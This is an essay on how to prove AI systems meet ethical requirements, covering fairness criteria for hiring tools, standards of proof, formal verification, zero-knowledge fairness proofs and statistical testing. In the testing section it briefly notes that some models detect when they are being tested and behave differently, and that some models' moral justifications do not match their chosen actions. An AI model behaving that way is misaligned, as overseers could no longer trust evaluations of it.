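# Proving That AI Systems Meet Ethical Requirements: Standards of Evidence and Their Effect on Developers

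## Ethical requirements, evidence and standards of proof

An ethical requirement for an AI system is a condition that the system should meet for moral reasons, such as not discriminating against job applicants or not deceiving its users. Governments, companies and universities have written many such requirements since the mid-2010s, and legislators have turned some into law. Checking whether a particular system meets a requirement is harder than writing one. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, observed that the industry lacked the tools and incentives to turn broad principles into verifiable criteria. Anyone who demands proof must also decide what counts as evidence, how strong it must be and who must produce it.

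Suppose an employer buys software that reads job applications and decides who goes on the shortlist, and the software must not discriminate by race or sex.

### From principle to verdict

Assessing a tool that shortlists applicants starts from a principle, fairness, which nobody can measure directly. The requirement narrows that principle to one duty in one setting: the tool must not discriminate against applicants. A criterion then replaces the requirement with a measurable condition, such as a maximum gap between the shares of men and women that the tool shortlists. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the tool meets the criterion, for example a log of last year's decisions. The verdict is a judgement about whether the evidence is strong enough. People make choices at every step, and the choice of criterion is usually the least visible.

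Guidance for developers often stops short of setting a pass mark. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, set out requirements under six principles, including fairness, privacy and truthfulness. They class hiring support as high-risk for fairness. They want developers to analyse systems for bias, disclose and reduce possible biases, and keep a human moderator involved in high-risk uses, but they don't specify what counts as passing. Their example of a biased system is a credit scorer that gives good scores to 85% of a majority group and 50% of a minority, and they write only that this "might indicate" a violation. They defend this caution by arguing that ethics offers no easy yes-or-no answers outside a context. That is reasonable for guidance, but a certifier has to decide whether a system passes.

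In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a numerical threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whatever its purpose (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

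The calculation takes one line. If the tool shortlists 50% of the applicants in Group A and 30% of those in Group B, then

impact ratio = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

which is below 0.8, so the tool fails. HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page for personnel managers, works through the same figures for a written test. The rule is only a rule of thumb, though. Under a further sentence that already stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a smaller gap may still amount to adverse impact. And nothing in the principle of fairness picks out 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9.

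The required ratio is also easy to reach in bad ways. An employer could add Group B applicants to the shortlist at random until it included 45% of them. The ratio would rise to 0.9 and the tool would pass, but suitable Group B applicants would still be passed over for others picked at random.

Corrêa and Mönig describe a different check, which they call causal. A tester changes the sensitive attribute, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the output changes. For the hiring tool, a tester could submit the same application under two names. A tool that ignores names would pass this test. But if it gives weight to home addresses and the city is racially segregated, it could still produce a ratio of 0.6 and fail the four-fifths rule.

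### Why no tool can satisfy every fairness criterion

Unlike the impact ratio, two other criteria take account of whether the tool picks the right people. A tool is calibrated if its ratings mean the same thing for every group, which requires that the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable is the same in each group, and so is the share of rejected applicants who are suitable. A tool has equal error rates if it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable applicants in each group and wrongly shortlists the same share of unsuitable ones. Both sound like things a fair tool should do, but a tool generally can't do both if the groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of applicants who are suitable.

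The table below compares two imaginary tools. Each group has 1,000 applicants, with a base rate of 50% in Group A and 38% in Group B. The tools differ only in how they treat Group B.

| | Group A, either tool | Group B, calibrated tool | Group B, equal-error tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 380 | 380 |
| Shortlisted | 500 | 300 | 428 |
| Suitable among the shortlisted | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 304 (71%) |
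| Suitable among the rejected | 100 (20%) | 140 (20%) | 76 (13%) |
| Share of suitable applicants wrongly rejected | 20% | 37% | 20% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants wrongly shortlisted | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Impact ratio against Group A | – | 0.60 | 0.86 |

With the calibrated tool, a shortlisted applicant from either group has an 80% chance of being suitable, but a suitable applicant from Group B is nearly twice as likely to be left off the shortlist as a suitable applicant from Group A. The equal-error tool removes that disadvantage and also passes the four-fifths rule. However, the chance that a shortlisted applicant is suitable is now 80% for Group A and 71% for Group B, so a manager who knows this has a reason to trust Group B's shortlisted applicants less.

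Better engineering doesn't remove the conflict unless it removes error altogether. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a scoring system can combine calibration with balanced errors only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. (Their version of balanced errors compares average scores: suitable people should get the same average score in each group, and so should unsuitable people.) Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, reached a closely related result from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

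FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, FNR is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, and FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it wrongly shortlists. If PPV is 80% and FNR is 20% for both groups, the formula gives an FPR of 20% for Group A and about 12% for Group B. This difference comes entirely from p, and it would be the same for a human recruiter with the same PPV and FNR.

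The table depends on information that employers rarely have, because no one learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. "Suitable" may just mean that past supervisors gave similar people good ratings, and if those supervisors were prejudiced, their prejudice explains part of the gap in base rates. An employer can calculate selection rates from only a record of who was selected, which is one practical attraction of the four-fifths rule.

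### Who may choose the criterion

A tool can be proved fair only relative to some criterion. The vendor of the calibrated tool could advertise that its ratings mean the same for everyone, and a critic could reply that it rejects too many suitable people from Group B. Both claims would be true, and more evidence wouldn't settle the argument because the vendor and the critic already agree on every number in the table.

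Mökander and Floridi call the choice among incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question". They think one function of an audit is to reach a resolution that people can defend in public even if it is imperfect, and they want governments to authorise independent agencies to do the auditing but keep the final power to impose sanctions. The developer has the weakest claim to choose the definition, because it can test its tool against all of them and then announce the one that the tool passes. An auditor paid by the developer doesn't have a much stronger claim. A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, has a mandate to decide. The people whom the tool will judge have a claim to be heard before it is used on them, and Corrêa and Mönig make their involvement a general requirement.

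Developers can still make further promises. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, distinguishes these from public minimums. It says assurance should let outsiders assess whether the claims made about a system have been substantiated, whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI, or both.

A mandated criterion can later be withdrawn, as the four-fifths rule shows. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule, while liability for disparate impact (the legal claim that rests on adverse impact) stays in the statute. This report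 warrants some caution, because TrustList is a small trade site and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) covers that day's vote on a different matter without mentioning the four-fifths rule. However, the report is consistent with the EEOC's published agenda, which projected final action for November. The National Law Review noted that the planned rescission would leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines.

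NPR reported that the EEOC voted to end the annual reports in which large companies gave the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. Those reports seldom proved discrimination by themselves, but investigators used them to decide where to look. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, warned that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. The chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that the EEOC can still subpoena data for an investigation, and argued that companies had misused the figures to favour some groups in hiring.

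### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and the standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. A regulator can change either without changing the other.

American disparate-impact law shifts the burden of proof between applicant and employer, and at each stage the party with the burden loses if neither side produces more evidence. The applicant must first show that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, which a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 can help show. The employer must then prove that the practice is a business necessity. According to HR-Guide, even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have served its purposes.

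The Justice Department's opinion would shift that balance. According to the National Law Review's summary, it requires claimants to prove both that a practice is unreasonable and that it caused the disparity. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders object to the opinion's position that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related". The opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. It may still affect how much evidence exists, because it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes.

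*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) argues more broadly that deploying AI in welfare, policing and hiring inverts the burden of proof. People must show that a system harmed them, while vendors rarely have to show that it works fairly for the communities it affects. It gives the example of a single parent whose benefits stop because a model has flagged her as a fraud risk, and who must now prove that she is honest.

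Lawyers express standards of proof in words. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, known in the United States as the preponderance of the evidence, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child in the United States, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the balance of probabilities corresponds clearly to a number, just over 50%. Commentators often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or 95% or higher, but courts mostly decline to set a figure.

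A statistician's 5% significance level limits how often a test rejects its starting assumption when that assumption is true. Although it resembles a criminal standard of proof, it does not give the probability that a particular verdict is right, which also depends on what share of the tested tools discriminate. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 hiring tools, of which 900 discriminate, with a test that wrongly passes 5% of the bad tools and rightly passes 90% of the good ones. The test passes 45 bad tools and 90 good ones. A third of the tools that pass discriminate, so a pass meets the balance of probabilities standard but not the clear and convincing evidence standard. If only 100 of the 1,000 discriminated, the same test would pass 5 bad tools and 810 good ones, and fewer than 1% of the tools that passed would discriminate.

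The starting assumption also assigns the burden of proof. The usual test for discrimination assumes that the tool treats the groups alike and looks for evidence against that. Suppose the tool has judged ten applicants from each group and shortlisted five from Group A and three from Group B. The ratio is again 0.6, but picking eight of the twenty at random would produce an uneven split 65% of the time. The tool therefore passes the test because there is too little data to show discrimination.

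If the assumption is reversed, the developer must show that the true ratio is at least 0.8. Even a tool that shortlisted five people from each group of ten would then fail, because at 95% confidence its true ratio could be as low as about 0.48. With 500 shortlisted from each group of 1,000, the lower limit rises to about 0.93 and the tool passes. Developers therefore have a reason to collect more data, whereas under the usual test they benefit from collecting little.

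### False passes, false fails and the stakes

An assessment can pass a tool that does not meet the requirement (a false pass) or fail one that does (a false fail). With the same evidence, a stricter standard produces fewer false passes but more false fails. Reducing both requires better evidence.

How strict to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a false pass, D the cost of a false fail, and q the probability, given the evidence, that the tool complies. Accepting the tool carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × C, and rejecting it carries an expected cost of q × D. Accepting is the better choice when

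q > C ÷ (C + D)

If a false pass is as bad as a false fail, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If a false pass is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and at nineteen times it is 95%. This simplification leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence and the effect of a stricter threshold on which developers find it worthwhile to apply. But it explains why one standard for every AI system would be a mistake.

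A false pass for the hiring tool harms rejected applicants, often without their knowledge. The vendor and the employer lose from a false fail, as do applicants if the tool would have been fairer than the recruiters it was meant to replace. A vendor that sets its own standard will tend to consider its own losses, and so set the standard too low.

*The Evidence Ladder* requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, without assigning monetary values. It ranks evidence in five levels: the developer's own lab tests, checks against historical data or simulations, independent audit, a monitored field trial, and certification with continuing review. Product recommendations that users can ignore need only lab tests or checks against historical data. Hiring screens need an independent audit and a monitored trial, and welfare decisions need a trial followed by certification.

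In the paper's worked example, auditors test a hiring screen on fresh data and report selection rates and error rates by group. The employer then runs the screen in two business units for six months and pauses it in any job family where a group's selection rate stays below the threshold for two weeks. The paper answers the objection that such demands would stifle innovation by arguing that they scale with the stakes and that small developers could share templates and test suites.

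The thresholds are "agreed ranges", with no numbers. The ladder therefore helps to decide how much evidence to ask for, but doesn't settle which criterion to use. Its ranking of evidence by type is also rough. A lab test on 50,000 varied applications could reveal more about selection rates than a trial with 200 applicants, although only the trial would show whether managers ever overrule the tool.

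An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated claims or criteria, like the yearly bias audit that New York City requires for hiring tools. Certification is a formal statement, usually from an independent body, that a system or organisation meets stated criteria. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent.

The first question is what evidence can show that a system complies, once someone with the authority to do so has chosen the criterion and set the standard. The second is whether requiring such proof changes what developers do. A vendor facing a stricter test might build a better tool, look for an easier test or keep the tool off the market.

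## Mathematical and cryptographic proof

A formal proof about an AI system has three parts: a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a precise specification of what the system must do, and a derivation showing that the specification holds in every situation the model allows. A computer can check the derivation. Tests cover only the cases that somebody ran. Constructing such proofs is called formal verification. Engineers have long used it on safety-critical software, but few have applied it to ethical requirements.

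### A drone that picks the least bad plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) considered uncrewed aircraft that have no good options left. The top layer of the control system is a program that holds beliefs and goals and chooses among plans. The researchers gave this program an ethical policy, a ranked list of things to avoid, and proved that it carries out "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

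*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and the same two colleagues, illustrates this. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. Landing in a field with people in it risks the gravest violation, at rank 5. Landing on an empty public road risks damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4. Landing in a field with power lines carries that same risk but also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, so the program picks the road.

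The researchers ran the proof on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't give way. The rules of the air require a right turn. If that fails, a planner offers three more plans (turn left, land at once or return to base) and labels each with the rules it might break. They used model checking, in which software works through every state the model can reach. In this case, it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. The researchers proved that whenever the chosen plan risks a violation, every other untried plan risks one at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

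The proof assumes that the designer knows every context in advance, that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, and that the planner's labels are correct. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a planner labelled a road empty when a cyclist was on it, the aircraft would land there and the proof would still be valid.

The proof also takes the policy as given, and an example in the paper shows why that matters. In a scenario where the brakes fail on a runway, the text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed code reverses the ranking. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a drone with that policy would drive straight at the other aircraft, and one could still prove that it follows its policy.

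### When the specification is wrong

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a more serious case. A smart home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which an action may have a bad side effect but may not use something bad as the means to something good. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. In a simulated fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the home would not evacuate people.

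The software applied the doctrine exactly as written, so it had no bug. Dennis and Fisher think that many people who reviewed the values and rules would have approved them, so they reject the idea that approval from the people affected makes verification unnecessary. The developers of the original system couldn't agree on how to fix the example.

Dennis and Fisher respond by separately verifying that the program follows its ethical theory and that it gives the right answer in scenarios where people already know it, such as always evacuating when there is a fire. The second check would catch the smart home's mistake, but it depends on somebody thinking of the scenario and on people agreeing about the answer. People often don't agree, as the conflict between fairness criteria shows. Researchers can still formalise one side of such a dispute. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Priya and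 Rao, who wrote ethical requirements in a logic of obligation and time and applied that logic to loan software and to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to very capable systems. The proposal also has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate, which anyone can audit, can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Above some level of risk, developers would carry the burden of proof.

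Their main argument is that testing can't provide this much confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this ruled out only certain programming faults. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof would leave the rest. Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a given DNA sequence is harmful, which Dickson thinks would require simulating a whole human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell,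 and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

One commenter replied that a verifier could answer a narrower question, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. That seems right, although such a check would not cover pathogens that nobody has listed.

A co-author of the proposal gave a more general answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model doesn't have to be exact. It has to be sound, which means that the range of outcomes it allows must include what really happens. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The co-author adds several safeguards:

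- A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller if they diverge.
- The guarantee can cover a short period, after which the system needs a new one.
- The specification can list states to avoid, which is easier than describing everything that people value.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, objected that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that it is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. Hatfield-Dodds said that without a demonstration project the programme was "vaporware", and argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that building only formally verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

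The main difficulty is building a world model that is sound and still tight enough to be useful. This is often possible for a machine with measurable limits, such as a train that must keep its distance from the next one. It is much harder when the harm depends on how people think and respond. A sound model of what readers might do with a chatbot's answer would have to allow for some reader misusing almost any answer, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, and the co-author's post doesn't provide one. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a review of the literature that even accurate predictions are not enough to establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

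### Which neural networks a verifier can handle

Unlike the drone's program, which is a set of explicit rules, a neural network consists only of arithmetic, often with millions of learned numbers called parameters. Researchers usually verify a modest property called local robustness, which means that if the network classifies an input x₀ correctly, it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of x₀.

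No one can try all of those inputs, so verifiers calculate with ranges. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One part of the network computes a + b, another computes a − b, and a third adds the results. The output is always 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier calculates that a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track that they depend on the same inputs, so it calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the output. If the specification requires an output below 3, this verifier can't confirm that the network meets it, even though the network does.

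Better verifiers track such dependencies. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into pieces and work through them until they prove every piece, find a counterexample or run out of time. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools need the network's weights and their own working data to fit on one graphics processor.

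*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This 94% success rate doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because researchers propose problems with these tools in mind and the entrants vote on which to include. The table lists some of the networks.

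| Network | Parameters | Inputs that the specification covers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for questions about whether a chatbot is human | 4,000 | Regions around known phrasings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value may change by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one changed pixel to small changes in all of them |

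The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems are easier because they let only a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are so hard to verify that the organisers of that benchmark cut them down to two or three layers, and these smaller versions classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even for a network that researchers trained to be easy to verify, which classifies 84% of its test images correctly, a verifier could prove robustness for only 66%.

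The chatbot filter is the closest of these to an ethical requirement, since it serves the duty not to deceive users about whether they are talking to a machine. Its makers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They drew a box around the numbers for each question and its rephrasings. The verifier must show that the filter recognises every point in each box. The proof doesn't cover wording that falls outside all the boxes, the language model that produces the numbers, or what the chatbot replies once the filter has recognised the question.

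Guarantees for large language models themselves are much narrower. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that calculates reliable limits on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt has some property, but an honesty requirement would have to hold for all prompts. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies extracted parts of a language model but explicitly disclaims a formal guarantee for every possible input.

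Verifiers make mistakes too. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check when a tool reports that a property holds. They describe requiring a checkable proof as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the code as it runs, and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

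### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. They typically use a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A regulator would have to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem, not the AI that wrote the proof.

AI is already helping to build verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning that its developers had AI write the code from instructions in ordinary language. Its score in the main track was 97% of α,β-CROWN's, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. AI may well extend the range of networks that people can verify.

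But this progress mostly concerns the derivation. Better theorem proving doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt that AI would improve models of the physical world in time to help, and it doesn't fix a bad specification. An AI could easily prove that the smart home obeys the principle of double effect even if its occupants would be left in a burning house.

AI could help people notice such mistakes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Such a search might find that the home will not evacuate at night. Somebody would still have to decide whether this is acceptable, which is easy in this case but harder when a fairness criterion helps one group at another's expense.

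### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Vendors often refuse to show their models to outsiders. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the hiring tool in the previous section, it could work like this:

1. The vendor combines the model's weights with a secret random number, puts them through a hash function and publishes the short string that comes out. This string, called a commitment, doesn't reveal the weights, and the vendor can't feasibly find different weights that match it.
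2. The regulator specifies a fairness criterion and the data to use. Both sides agree on a public sequence of arithmetic steps that calculates the score.
3. The vendor runs the calculation in private. It then produces a proof that the weights behind the commitment give the score that it claims.
4. The regulator checks the proof without seeing the weights. A vendor that lied about the score would have only a negligible chance of passing.
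5. Whenever the tool judges an applicant, the vendor supplies another proof, that this decision came from the same committed weights and the applicant's own data. If the vendor has switched to a different model, it can't produce a valid proof.

In an ordinary audit, a vendor could show the auditor one model and use another on the public. The last step addresses this weakness, as does hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of which software it is running. *FairProof* (2024) combines a commitment with a certificate for each person that gives a cautious estimate of how fair the model is for inputs like theirs. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), each client gives the auditor a commitment to their query, so the provider can't alter the recorded queries before the audit without being caught.

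Proving times have fallen enough to make proofs practical for models of moderate size. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 47 billion parameters would need about four days. That might be acceptable for a yearly audit, but it covers only one proof about the model as a whole, and Step 5 needs a new proof for every decision.

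The choice of data is a bigger problem than speed. Suppose the hiring tool favours applicants from certain suburbs, where few members of Group B live. If the vendor picks the test data, it can choose Group B applicants who live there and truthfully prove an impact ratio of 0.95, while the ratio among real applicants is 0.6. The cryptography guarantees that the vendor calculated the ratio correctly from the test data, but not that those data were representative.

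The regulator could choose the data and reveal them only after the vendor has committed to a model, so the vendor couldn't tune the tool to the test. It could also use the protected records of real queries, if somebody knows which group each applicant belongs to. *FairZK* avoids using a specific dataset by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the inputs. This prevents the vendor from picking convenient applicants, but somebody has to vouch for the aggregates.

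### Which criteria suit proof

Proof works best for criteria that concern only the model's own calculations. One example is the check that submits the same application under two names. A tester can try a few thousand pairs, but a proof could cover every application the tool accepts. The specification has to compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard language couldn't express until version 2.0 came out in 2026. The methods above could realistically produce such a proof for a small network that reads qualifications and years of experience from a form, but not for a large language model that reads whole CVs.

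The four-fifths rule is different because the impact ratio depends on who applies. The same model could give a ratio of 0.9 in one city and 0.6 in another. A regulator could therefore require proof that one fixed model made every decision and that changing an applicant's name never changed the result, but it would need data on real applicants to find out whom the tool shortlists.

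## Statistical evidence from tests and from use

Test results and records of use can provide information that a proof leaves out, such as whom a hiring tool actually shortlists. Applying this evidence to new cases means treating the collected cases as a sample, so it matters how many there are and how they were chosen.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot must never tell a user that it is human. Its developer runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no violation.

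### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the chatbot breaks the rule in one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run unlikely, so the usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

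p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30, because a surgeon who has never seen a particular complication may not have operated often enough to encounter it.

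For the chatbot, 1,000 conversations without a violation give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. If it holds 100,000 conversations a day, the tests are compatible with up to 300 violations a day. The developer would need about three million clean trials to rule out a rate of one in a million. Even a system that fails once in a million uses would fail about 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes the point that, at this scale, deployed models will regularly produce failures that developers had almost no chance of seeing in tests.

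A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, and a second raises it to about 6.3 ÷ n. The developer can fix the fault, but the repaired chatbot is a different system, so strictly the count of trials starts again from zero. Even if every trial is clean, tests can only support a claim that the failure rate is below some figure, not that the chatbot never fails.

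### When the number of tests overstates the evidence

The results of tests on AI systems are rarely statistically independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

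The third column below shows what the result would have been if every error were independent.

| Model | Right on a single try | All sixteen right, if errors were independent | All sixteen right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The measured figures are lower than the single-try figures because one wrong answer makes the whole family count as failed. They are higher than the figures that assume independent errors because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

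The rule of three can give too low an upper limit when trials are clustered. Suppose the chatbot's developer reaches three million trials by running 1,000 test conversations 3,000 times each. If the chatbot either always or never breaks the rule in a given conversation, the repeats add no information. The upper limit is still 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, rather than one in a million.

Testing a new wording of a question provides more evidence than repeating the same wording. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three in its family, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation. By that formula, the 544 questions provide about as much information as 340 to 430 independent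 ones. In most families where one of these models failed a question, it failed only one of the four, so a tester who tried a single wording would usually have missed the problem.

Different models also make the same mistakes. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11. A developer that uses a second model to check the first one's answers may therefore get less protection than the two models' separate error rates suggest.

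A sample also has to resemble real use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test, so GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of about 2% does not estimate how often it fails on everyday questions. (Individual volunteers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, and nobody measured how consistent they were.) A developer's own tests may instead be easier than real use. The chatbot's test conversations might all contain a polite "are you a robot?", whereas a real user might ask after an hour of talking about a divorce. The 0.3% limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, and some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

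Another problem is that the test may have been in the model's training data. The model can then pass by recalling the answers, so a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave in new cases. To prevent this, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

Finally, a person or a model has to detect the failures. A language model graded the answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and a second model judged that only about 3% of those marked wrong might be right. The opposite error, missing a violation, is more damaging when a test records no violations. If the chatbot's grader catches only half of the violations, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

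### Tests of moral judgement

A test can be large, new to the model and accurately graded, and still measure the wrong thing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) examined language models as substitutes for people in surveys. One model, Scout, repeated its own answers about 93% of the time, more often than people do. This consistency didn't make its answers valid, because about 21% of the time it gave contradictory answers to personality questions with opposite meanings.

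This matters a great deal for tests of moral judgement, the simplest of which describe a situation and compare the model's verdict with a label people have chosen. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that the moral reasons for an action are often more important than the action, and that scoring final answers ignores the shortcuts a model may take to reach them. A model could learn, for instance, that stories containing the word "lied" usually describe behaviour labelled as wrong.

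*MoReBench* (2025) scores models on their moral reasoning. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, which experts wrote to specify what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. The criteria include identifying the relevant considerations, weighing trade-offs and giving advice someone could act on. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict their results on MoReBench, so a regulator can't infer moral reasoning from general ability.

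A model can write good reasons without acting on them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models on a six-stage scale from developmental psychology. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, regardless of their size or the prompt. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. Some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose. The paper interprets this as "moral ventriloquism", meaning the models learned the style of mature moral reasoning in training, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

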